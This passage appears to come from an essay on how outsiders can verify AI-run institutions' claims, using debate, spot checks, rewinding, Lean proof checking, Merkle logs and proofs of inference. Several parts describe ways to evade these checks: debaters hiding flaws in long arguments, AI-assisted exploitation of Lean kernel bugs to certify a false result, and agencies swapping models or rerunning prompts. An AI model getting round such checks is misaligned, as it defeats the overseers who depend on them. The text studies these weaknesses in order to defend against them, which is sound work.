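Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed that assumption for a narrower range of problems. In the simplest version of their doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out all $T$ steps of her computation, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. Both debaters do work roughly proportional to $T\log T$, while the verifier makes a constant number of oracle queries however large $T$ is. However, the argument has to be written out in full, in steps that people could check given enough time.

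People also disagree with one another, so the 2023 paper includes a version for uncertain judgements. In its example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the verifier asks raters and checks whether the proportion is close to her estimate. The number of ratings grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how far small errors in such estimates can shift the final conclusion. If $K$ stays constant as the review gets longer, so does the number of ratings, but this "constant amount of human judgement" can still be enormous. With $K=1$, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed point. The constants were presumably chosen to make the proof easy, and a practical version would need far fewer ratings.

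### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a serious problem that arose when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but the honest one could only reply that some step must be wrong and that any particular step was unlikely to be the wrong one.

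Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is composite. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some $X$ and none above $X$ either, so it must be prime. One of these two statements is false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors, and repeating the game would amount to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. The physics arguments worried them more, because the honest ones were also long and fragile. Less than half of one honest argument's tree of supporting claims contained around 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim to side with the honest debater.

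An agency could easily do this by defending its treatment of carers with a thousand separate findings about different groups and offices. Its opponent might know from the totals that carers do badly, but be unable to tell which finding is false. A judge who checks one finding at random will probably find it sound, and a judge who distrusts every long argument will reject honest ones too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could have established by writing out the whole argument for a checker, which is a good deal less than PSPACE.

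Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose dividing the work differently. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into $q$ subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A human judges only the last round.

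Suppose that exactly one of $q$ subclaims is false and neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of $1/q$ of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one. Her reward is proportional to Bob's error, which is only $1/q$ on a true subclaim. If she hides the flaw in the same way one level down, his error shrinks to about $1/q^2$. Hiding the flaw therefore works against Alice, because she wins only if she can show where Bob is wrong.

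The protocol also rejects some true arguments. An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims make only small changes to the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most of them do. A sixth of all the studies would have to be badly flawed before the majority disappeared. The paper gives this argument a stability of $\rho=4$, meaning that the chance of overturning the conclusion is at most four times the chance of error in each study. A chain of reasoning in which every step matters has a much higher $\rho$, which makes it less stable. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability.

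The amount of computation Bob may need is another reason for caution. Its upper bound includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ and grows as the argument becomes deeper or less stable. With $\rho=4$, the bound improves on writing out a very deep argument in full only if $q$ is above 16, and by then $2^{3q}$ exceeds $10^{15}$. Trained models might need far less computation than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

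### What debate takes for granted

Debate can give a weak judge a great deal of reach, on several conditions:

- One debater argues for the truth and is roughly as capable as its opponent. A much weaker one may not notice the lie, or may lose while defending a correct objection.
- The debaters gain by beating each other and have no way to profit from an agreement.
- The judge decides the last small dispute correctly.
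- The evidence is available, and nobody can forge the parts that a debater shows to the judge.
- The argument breaks down into steps in which an honest debater can find a flaw, or else it is stable enough for prover-estimator debate.

The honest debater is the hardest part of debate to supply. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that one can realistically assume two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), who advocate debate, describe the method in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* as using "another superhuman system" to point out flaws.

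This makes a weak checker much less appealing to the public. The judge can be an ordinary person, but someone has to supply an AI about as good as the agency's to argue the other side. If the agency runs both debaters, or both come from the same supplier, the public has little reason to expect a real contest. A rival company's model would be better, at least if its owner benefits from exposing errors.

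### Spot checks with a single prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi do without the second debater by limiting which claims the verifier can check. They call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if changing up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers never changes the result. A prover defending a false result then has to falsify more than that fraction of the answers, so the verifier can easily find an error by checking answers at random.

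Their most efficient protocol for robust computations works like this:

1. The prover lists every question that the computation put to the oracle, with the answers, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It can no longer change the list without being caught.
2. It proves, with standard cryptographic methods, that the computation gives the claimed result if those answers are right.
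3. The verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are false, the probability that $k$ random checks find none of them is below $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. So the verifier needs $O(1/\varepsilon)$ oracle queries, regardless of the computation's size.

Suppose the agency declares that fewer than 6% of its refusals were unreasonable, when a panel of officials would put the figure at 8%. It would then have to misreport the panel's view in more than 2% of cases. About 150 random checks would expose at least one false answer with 95% probability, and about 700 would leave less than one chance in a million of missing them all. These numbers are the same for 20,000 refusals as for 20 million. But if the true figure were 6.1%, the agency would have to falsify only one answer in a thousand,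 and the verifier would need about 3,000 checks for the same 95% probability. A single false answer could be enough to support the claim that no refusal was unreasonable, so the verifier would again have to ask about nearly every case.

An ordinary random sample would work as well as the protocol for a simple percentage. The protocol is more useful when the conclusion comes from a long calculation based on the judgements, such as a model that uses officials' assessments to forecast the cost of a rule change. The verifier can then confirm the calculation without repeating it.

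Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural to require robustness of conclusions that depend on human judgement, since a result that a few mistaken answers could overturn isn't worth much. That is reasonable for statistics about an agency, but not for an individual claimant, whose payment may depend on one official's answer to one question. They also treat the oracle as a function with a single right answer, but officials disagree. If a second official differed from the first in 10% of cases, an honest agency would fail about 15 of the 150 checks. The verifier would have to tolerate some mismatches, or put each question to several people and take the majority view, as the paper suggests.

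### Who is in a position to check?

In the methods so far, the verifier chooses its questions after the prover has committed itself. A newspaper might prefer a certificate that the agency publishes once and any reader can check. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, show that robustness alone doesn't make such certificates possible. They construct short proofs for robust computations, but checking one requires a secret key that hides which answers the check will examine. If the check is public and has no randomness of its own, a dishonest prover can see which answers it will examine and falsify others. They prove that no such check can prevent this if it uses few oracle queries and a short set of public parameters, even when the computation only takes a majority vote. So either an inspector keeps the key and everyone else trusts the inspector,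 or the agency has to answer each sceptic separately.

Public certificates are possible if the oracle signs its answers. Suppose a bank digitally signs every balance it reports to the agency. Goldwasser and Kalai show that the agency can then publish a short proof that it calculated correctly from balances the bank signed. Anyone can check the proof without contacting the bank, even if the conclusion depends on a single figure.

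Signatures also help with privacy. Ideally, an outsider could confirm that the agency had good grounds to refuse someone without reading about her family. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that this is impossible in general when the conclusion depends on an oracle, even if the verifier has plenty of time and even with debate. This is because the verifier has to ask the question to check an official's answer, and the question contains the private facts. The paper also shows that if the answers are signed, the verifier can check the conclusion and learn nothing else.

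The public then has to trust whoever signs. A bank has little reason to lie about a claimant's savings, but an official can sign "no good cause" after a glance at the file, and the signature will still be valid. The agency's own AI can also produce a valid signature if it holds the key.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on the prover being a computer program. The verifier saves a snapshot of the AI's state, asks a question, then restores the snapshot and asks a different question. The AI has no memory of the earlier question, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. This replaces the cryptographic fingerprint, and the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues see that as an advantage as AI brings more scrutiny to the unproven assumptions behind cryptography.

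The protocol still needs robustness and $O(1/\varepsilon)$ oracle queries. In a test on artificial computations that consulted a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the verifier made a median of about 76 queries. Running the largest computation directly would have taken $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) queries, and checking it took an eighth of the time. That time excludes a preparatory step in which the verifier reads the description of the whole computation once.

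Rewinding works only for someone who controls the machine the AI runs on. A citizen who can only send messages to the agency's server can't restore it to an earlier state, and can't tell whether the agency did so on request. The guarantee also fails if the AI can write to storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI that handles real claims writes to case files all day, so an inspector would need an isolated copy and some assurance that the copy matches the system that made the decisions. A court or regulator could demand this access by law.

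### The agency's claims

The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Access the verifier needs | What must be specified exactly | How robust the claim must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof | The input, and a prover that answers questions | The whole computation | No requirement, because there is no oracle |
| Debate | The evidence in dispute, and an honest, capable opponent for the prover | How the steps lead to the conclusion | One answer may decide it, except in prover-estimator debate, which needs stability |
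| Spot checks (Chen and colleagues) | The oracle, for $O(1/\varepsilon)$ answers | Everything except the oracle's answers | It must survive a fraction $\varepsilon$ of wrong answers |
| Rewinding (Guan and colleagues) | The same, plus control of the prover's machine | The same | The same |
| Signed answers (Goldwasser and Kalai) | The signer's public key | The same | No requirement |

The woman who left work to care for her parent received a refusal on two grounds, her savings and the lack of good cause. She can easily check whether the recorded savings exceed the limit without a protocol, because that question is fully specified. An interactive proof would be worth using only for a much longer calculation, such as next year's budget. To check whether the recorded figure is true, she needs evidence from her bank. A signed balance would show how much was in that account on that day, but not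 whether she has another account.

Good cause depends on an official's judgement. The claimant needs only one or two answers about her own case, so the easiest check is to have another official read the file. This becomes a lot of work only when a million claimants want the same check. For the agency's record as a whole, spot checks can support the claim that fewer than 6% of its decisions were unreasonable, provided the actual rate is well below 6%. Showing that none was unreasonable requires an opponent who could find any exception, and the public would have to take that opponent's silence as evidence.

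None of the theorems covers the claim that the rules serve their purpose, because nobody has written down a computation whose output would settle it. People could still hold a debate about the claim, but no theorem guarantees that the honest side has a winning strategy.

Incomplete records are a separate problem, because every one of these protocols takes the input as given. Irving and colleagues remark that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. If the woman's letter about her parent never reached her file, the agency can still prove that it decided correctly on the file it had.

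## What can a machine-checked proof establish for an outsider?

A claimant can check her own payment with a calculator. But an outsider needs an argument about the agency's program itself to know whether it would pay the right amount on *every* file, including files nobody has submitted yet. The agency can supply that argument as a formal proof, and a small program can check the whole proof without further input from the agency.

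People write machine-checked proofs in a proof assistant, which combines a language for exact statements and proofs with a small program, the kernel, that accepts or rejects each step. Checking a step doesn't require understanding where the argument is heading. Suppose a proof has already established that the square of every even number is even, and that 6 is even. If the next step concludes that 36 is even, the kernel substitutes 6 for the variable, confirms that 6 has been proved even, multiplies 6 by 6, and accepts the step.

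It also doesn't matter who or what found the steps. The proof assistant that most mathematicians now use is a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, according to *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026). A formal proof is therefore a certificate much like those that define NP, except that it can be any length.

Until recently, such certificates took too much work for most purposes. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. It produced about six billion tokens (fragments of words) in the process, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The kernel checks proofs the same way it did before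 AI, but the proofs are longer.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is the clearest case so far of a weak checker settling a strong system's claim. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, which was found with the company's AI, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 modules. At 50 lines to a page and a page a minute, a person reading eight hours a day would need about two years to finish it, and would probably not understand much of it.

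Sutherland (2026) posted results the same day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean can export a proof as a plain list of definitions and theorems, which in this case has 1,468,418 entries and fills 61.6 GB. Two checkers, which have no mathematical ability beyond applying Lean's rules, were run on the list. One, con-leche, accepted the whole list in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and the other, nanoda, took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80.

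Con-leche needed about 50 GB of memory. The standard tool for the complete check needs roughly 100 GB, plus 70 GB of disk. That rules out most laptops, but a newspaper or a university department could rent a large enough machine for an afternoon. Sutherland had an AI agent run the checks and published the commands, which fit in a few lines, so others can run them instead of relying on the agent's report.

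A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof against four criteria. They took these from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post in which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how to judge AI-written Lean code:

1. The formal statement is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
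2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same export.
3. The theorem proved in the code is that vetted statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is logically valid. Several kernels, by different programmers and in different programming languages, accepted the export.

Computers settled everything on this list except the first item. The statement comes from Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems that the Lean community maintains. In ordinary notation it reads: for every complex number $s$, if $\zeta(s)=0$, $s \ne 1$ and $s$ is not one of $-2, -4, -6, \dots$, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. Here $\zeta$ is Riemann's zeta function, and $s \ne 1$ is required because $\zeta$ has no proper value at 1. If somebody had mistyped that condition as $s = 1$, the theorem would concern a single point and have a very short proof, which every kernel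 would rightly accept. Only a person who knows what the Riemann hypothesis is about would notice the error.

The checkers did not always reach a verdict. Older versions of con-leche and of a related checker, con-ron, could not check the proof because they didn't support one of its constructions. A third checker ran out of its allotted steps on five modules and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. Such failures take an afternoon to fix in mathematics, but at a benefits agency they would keep a claimant waiting.

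### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, which says that you will always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean's official kernel and another checker, nanoda, both accepted the disproof, even though it did not refute the conjecture.

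de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how it got through. Lean's creator, de Moura traces the failure to a rare kind of definition, in which the official kernel skipped one expression without checking that it made sense. With nonsense in that spot, the kernel would accept a proof of "false", and every other statement follows from that. Nanoda did check the spot, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof used exactly the kind of nonsense that this second bug let through. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's, and Kumar cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report. The Lean team posted a fix for the official kernel within an hour of hearing about the problem.

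Patrick Hulin had found another shortly before with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), though only hostile code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then found several more with an AI specialised in cybersecurity.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that a second kernel is worth having. A veteran of the rival system Isabelle, Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and suggests that the second checker may fail too. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the bugs Selsam found. Selsam had searched for those bugs deliberately, and nobody had used them to try to pass off a false theorem. But outsiders mainly worry about a producer who searches deliberately,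 so Selsam's search is the more relevant test. To get a false proof past several kernels, a producer needs compatible flaws in all of them. The number of kernels can overstate the protection, however, because kernels can share flaws. The checker lean4lean had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design.

Lean's developers have since proved properties of the checkers themselves. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm cannot accept a proof of "false". Con-ron is a translation of con-leche into Rust, another programming language, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. Since the two rely on different compilers, a compiler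 bug that made one accept an invalid proof would be unlikely to make the other accept it too.

Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. So one company's AI produced both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a program that certified it. But Lean's official kernel, which predates both, checked con-leche's consistency proof, and nanoda separately accepted the Riemann proof, so this isn't quite a regress of AI reviewing AI. The checking ends with fixed programs that anyone can read and rerun. An outsider still has to trust set theory, the official kernel's check of one particular proof, some compilers and the hardware.

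Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that they have never seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. That is reassuring about today's agents, but less so about an agency that keeps whichever version of its AI gets the most proofs accepted.

Most people will never run a proof checker themselves. Believing a theorem because Lean has checked it is "basically an appeal to authority", according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). That seems right for anyone who only reads the announcement. But trusting a Lean proof differs from trusting a ministry's assurance, because any sceptic with a rented server can repeat the check, and one honest sceptic is enough to expose a failure.

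### Proving the wrong thing

A kernel does not check whether the formal statement is the one people wanted proved. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, paper 194 concerns Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw a paper, some code and the word "verified" could easily have assumed that it did.

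Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem can take serious work. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. An expert sees the error at once. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to judge, because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully.

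Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The theorem lists all objects of a certain kind, so leaving one out by mistake would probably have made the statement false and impossible to prove. But a successful proof is evidence only against mistakes that make a statement too strong. A mistake that makes a statement too weak, as in the version of the Riemann hypothesis with $s=1$, makes it easier to prove. An agency defending its own software has an incentive to prefer weak statements.

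An AI-run institution's plain-language explanations may also differ from what it has proved. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, the result can compile while following a different argument. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. The theorem is still proved, provided its Lean statement is right, because the kernel checks only the Lean version. But a claimant receives a letter rather than the Lean file, and if the letter's reasoning differs from the proof's, the proof doesn't show that the letter's reasoning is correct.

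Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the other undecidability results, this one applies to methods that must work for every text, while a legislature only has to make its own formula unambiguous.

### A benefit formula

Suppose the law sets a monthly benefit of

$$\text{benefit} = \max(0,\; A - 0.6 \times \text{income}),$$

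with $A = 900$. Someone who earns 1,000 receives 300, and someone who earns 1,500 or more receives nothing. The agency's program multiplies income by 0.6 to get $t$. If $t \ge A$, it pays 0, and otherwise it pays $A - t$.

The agency can prove that the program pays what the formula gives for every income by checking two cases. If $t \ge A$, then $A - t$ is zero or negative, so the maximum is 0, which is what the program pays. If $t < A$, then $A - t$ is positive, so the maximum is $A - t$, which is again what the program pays. These cases cover every possible income, so the proof tells an inspector more than testing the program on a million incomes would.

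A kernel would probably reject the agency's first attempt at this proof. Somebody who earns 1,000.01 is due 299.994, which nobody can pay, and the formula doesn't specify whether to round up or down. Many programs also store 0.6 as a binary fraction that is slightly off. The agency would have to specify the rounding and prove the theorem for the arithmetic its computers actually do. This is tedious, but it reveals a choice that a programmer would otherwise have made without telling anyone.

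Now suppose the agency writes 0.65 in both the program and the formal statement. The claimant who earns 1,000 gets 250 instead of 300, and the proof still passes every kernel. The proof also depends on the definition of income. "Income" in the statute may mean the whole household's income after tax, averaged over a year, while the program uses last month's gross pay. Finding either error requires comparing the specification (the exact statement of what the program is supposed to do) with the law. A welfare adviser could do that for a one-line formula, but 5,000 lines would take a team that included lawyers and programmers. Nor can a proof about the program show whether the income recorded in the file is correct.

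The Riemann case suggests a way to limit the problem. Mathlib already had a formal statement, so Alpöge didn't get to choose one, and two tools confirmed that the proof matched it. Likewise, a legislature could publish a formal specification along with the law and require the agency to prove that its program meets it. The experts would then have to read the specification only once, for everybody, and the agency couldn't quietly weaken it.

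Outsiders could also write short specifications and demand proofs of them. A welfare charity might ask for a proof that earning more never leaves a claimant worse off. The claimant's total is $900 + 0.4 \times \text{income}$ below an income of 1,500 and just the income above that, so the total always rises and the proof is easy. A journalist might ask for a proof that changing the nationality field never changes the payment. Such specifications are much easier to read than the full formula, but they cover less. For example, a program that wrongly reduced the payment by 0.65 of income instead of 0.6 would still satisfy both.

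### Proofs about software in use

Proofs about deployed software now exist on a scale that would have seemed implausible a few years ago. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. Claude turned these tests into the general claim that no input causes a crash, including inputs the tests never tried, and proved it.

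OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions takes some 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Along the way, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. The proofs are about the compiled code that the processor runs, so an error in the compiler cannot undermine them.

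The guarantee covers only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of one type of processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). If the model differs from the real machine, the proof may not apply.

"Does not crash" is also about the easiest specification to write, because it is nearly the same for every program and nobody has to work out what the program is for. A benefits program that paid everyone zero would satisfy it. Proving that software does its job requires an independent description of that job, which already exists for some software. For example, OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for a compression format matches the format's published standard.

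In a similar Google DeepMind project, AI agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions, according to Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026). The proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging and leaves out the rest of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that were verified. A regulator would benefit from adopting this rule, because "our payment system is formally verified" could mean that the system computes the statutory amount, or only that it never crashes.

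### Law written as code

Benefit law has no published standard like those for compression formats, but people have tried to write one. In the 1980s Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues turned much of the British Nationality Act into a logic program. It could chain together the rules about birthplace and parents' status, but the user had to say whether conditions such as "good character" were met.

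In France, Denis Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit law. Statutes tend to state a general rule and then add exceptions, sometimes many articles later, and Catala lets code follow the same order. Lawyers and programmers work through the text together, with each provision next to the code that implements it. The designers proved that the central steps of the translation from Catala into ordinary code preserve its meaning. When they coded the French family benefits, they also found a bug in the official implementation. But they can't prove that the Catala text matches the statute, because the statute is written in ordinary French, so lawyers have to check the match by reading both.

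Nobody seems to have measured how much of an institution's work such specifications could cover, and the amount must vary greatly between institutions. The formula is most of the decision for a flat-rate child benefit, but only the last step after a long assessment for a disability benefit. A machine-checked proof could establish only that the imaginary agency applied the formula and that its record-keeping software never overwrites an old entry.

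Nearly all of the agency's decisions include a calculation, so a proof would apply to nearly all of them, but it would settle few of the disputes. For the woman who left her job to care for her parent, the program would receive "good cause" as a yes or a no, much as it was done with "good character" in the 1980s. The agency could then prove that a "no" always leads to a refusal, but she never disputed that.

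## What can records and samples show about an institution's decisions?

The woman who left her job to care for her parent says she sent the agency a letter about it. A proof about the agency's software covers what the program does with any file, so it can't show whether her letter was added to her file. She needs an audit trail to check that, which is a record of inputs, decisions and actions that lets others reconstruct what happened. But the agency keeps this record and may have reasons to change it.

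### A log that the agency can't quietly rewrite

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a 256-bit number, called its hash. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A brute-force search would need about $2^{128}$ attempts, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

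In 1979 the cryptographer Ralph Merkle worked out how to use hashes to commit to a long list. If the agency's log has one million entries, the method works like this:

1. The agency attaches a random number to each entry and hashes the two together. Without the random number, a nosy neighbour could guess a short entry, such as "refused, no good cause", and confirm the guess from its hash.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half a million. It repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. That takes 20 rounds, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million.
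3. It publishes the root.

The whole structure is a Merkle tree. To check an entry, the claimant asks for an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the 20 partner hashes on the path from her entry to the root. She hashes her own copy of the entry, joins the result to the first partner, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining partner. If the final hash matches the published root, the log contains the entry exactly as she has it. The 20 hashes total 640 bytes, and a phone can do the arithmetic in less than a millisecond. A billion entries would need only 30 hashes.

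If the agency rewrites or deletes an old entry, the root changes. A similarly short *consistency proof* shows that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, so the agency can only add entries. The agency's AI, however strong, can't get around this without breaking the hash function.

The agency could still give one root to the claimant and another to a court. Making sure everybody uses the same root, for instance by printing it in the official gazette every day, would prevent this.

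### Certificate Transparency

The web already relies on logs like this. Websites prove their identity with certificates issued by a limited number of trusted organisations. In 2011 an intruder at one of these, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, created more than 500 false certificates, one of which was used to intercept the Gmail traffic of people in Iran. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public Merkle-tree logs in which issuers record the certificates they create. Chrome has required new certificates to be logged since 2018.

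In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, issued by a subsidiary of the security company Symantec. Symantec said its staff had created 23 such certificates as tests, but Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec eventually admitted to another 164 for real websites and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. Nothing in the log had marked the first certificate as false. Google spotted the problem because it knew which certificates it had requested, much as the claimant knows which letters she sent.

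A log can't show events that were never entered in it. Under Certificate Transparency, Chrome rejects any new certificate that lacks signed receipts from the logs, which makes unlogged certificates useless. A legislature could similarly make the agency's refusals invalid unless they carry an inclusion proof. It could also require the agency to return a signed receipt for every letter. If the woman had a receipt but the log had no matching entry, she could prove that the agency had lost or dropped her letter. To stop the agency from withholding receipts, the post office or a court could run the intake.

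This works only for events that somebody expects to see. Payments leave a second trace in the treasury's bank account, which auditors can compare with the log, but refusals leave no such trace because no money moves. If the AI leaves a claim at the bottom of a queue for eight months, there may be no decision to log.

### Which model made the decision?

The log preserves what the agency wrote down, but the agency may have written that its approved model refused the claim when a cheaper one did. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users can't currently check which model answered them, and that the output alone doesn't reliably show it. Auditors have the same problem. The report on *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that an outside evaluation of one version of a model may no longer be valid for a modified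 version.

One solution is a proof of inference. The agency publishes a commitment to its model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. For each decision, it then proves that running the model with those weights on a particular prompt gives a particular reply. Running a model is mostly multiplication and addition, so the agency can use the technique from the 3-SAT protocol, in which random numbers take the place of variables. The agency derives the random numbers from hashes of its messages in the proof, so it can publish the proof once and anybody can check it later. If the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true, it is called a zero-knowledge proof.

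Until recently, such proofs took too long to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token reply if the prover starts again for every token. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved an entire 4,096-token sequence on a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, using one graphics processor (GPU). Much of that apparent gain comes from proving the whole text at once. Solberg puts the improvement over the older system at 40 to 64 times per parameter and token.

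A proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but it costs only 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. If each case fits within that length, the agency could prove a million decisions a year for $64,000 with three GPUs. Checking a proof takes only 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor.

Sable has two restrictions. Its proofs cover an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic can give slightly different results between runs. The integer version's top token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions, so the imaginary agency would have to use the integer version for its real decisions. The proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that they would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs. The agency makes that many decisions in a week, so it would have to use a model whose weights are already public.

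Anthropic's system, FlashProve, keeps the weights secret. It can handle a model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's computing requirements at 71 to 93 times those of processing the prompt. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof covers 1,024 tokens of text, or about two pages, and by default checks only the next token. If the agency's model ends its work with "grant" or "refuse", that token could be the decision, but most case files are longer than two pages.

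Proving only part of the computation is much faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover puts the model's intermediate values into a Merkle tree and reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing to the values takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking them takes 12, whereas an older system needs 388 seconds for a full proof on a 7-billion-parameter model. Song's system checks randomly chosen blocks of the computation. With its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. That is enough to catch an agency that uses a cheaper model for whole cases, but not to protect a claimant whose refusal may depend on a single "not".

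Trusted hardware adds less computing overhead than any of these. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. The chip hashes the software and weights as they load, then uses the key to sign a statement of what is running. Outsiders check the signature against the manufacturer's public key. Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed most queries by less than 7%.

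Hardware attestation requires more trust than a cryptographic proof, which rests on mathematical assumptions and on checking software that anybody can inspect. With attestation, as Song notes, outsiders have to trust the manufacturer's keys, its firmware, and the chip's ability to protect secrets from someone who measures it closely. In October 2025 researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD machines with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an agency with its own data centre has. Attestation is therefore more convincing when somebody independent of the agency holds the machines.

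Both methods take the prompt as given, so the agency can prove that it used the right model even if the model refused the woman based on incorrect facts. The agency could also run the model on five summaries of her case and keep the reply it preferred. Sable draws its randomness from a number that the client supplies, which stops the agency from rerunning the same prompt until it gets the reply it wants, but the agency can still reword the summary. And if an official decides the case first and then asks the model to write up the reasons, the record will show nothing wrong.

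### How many decisions to check

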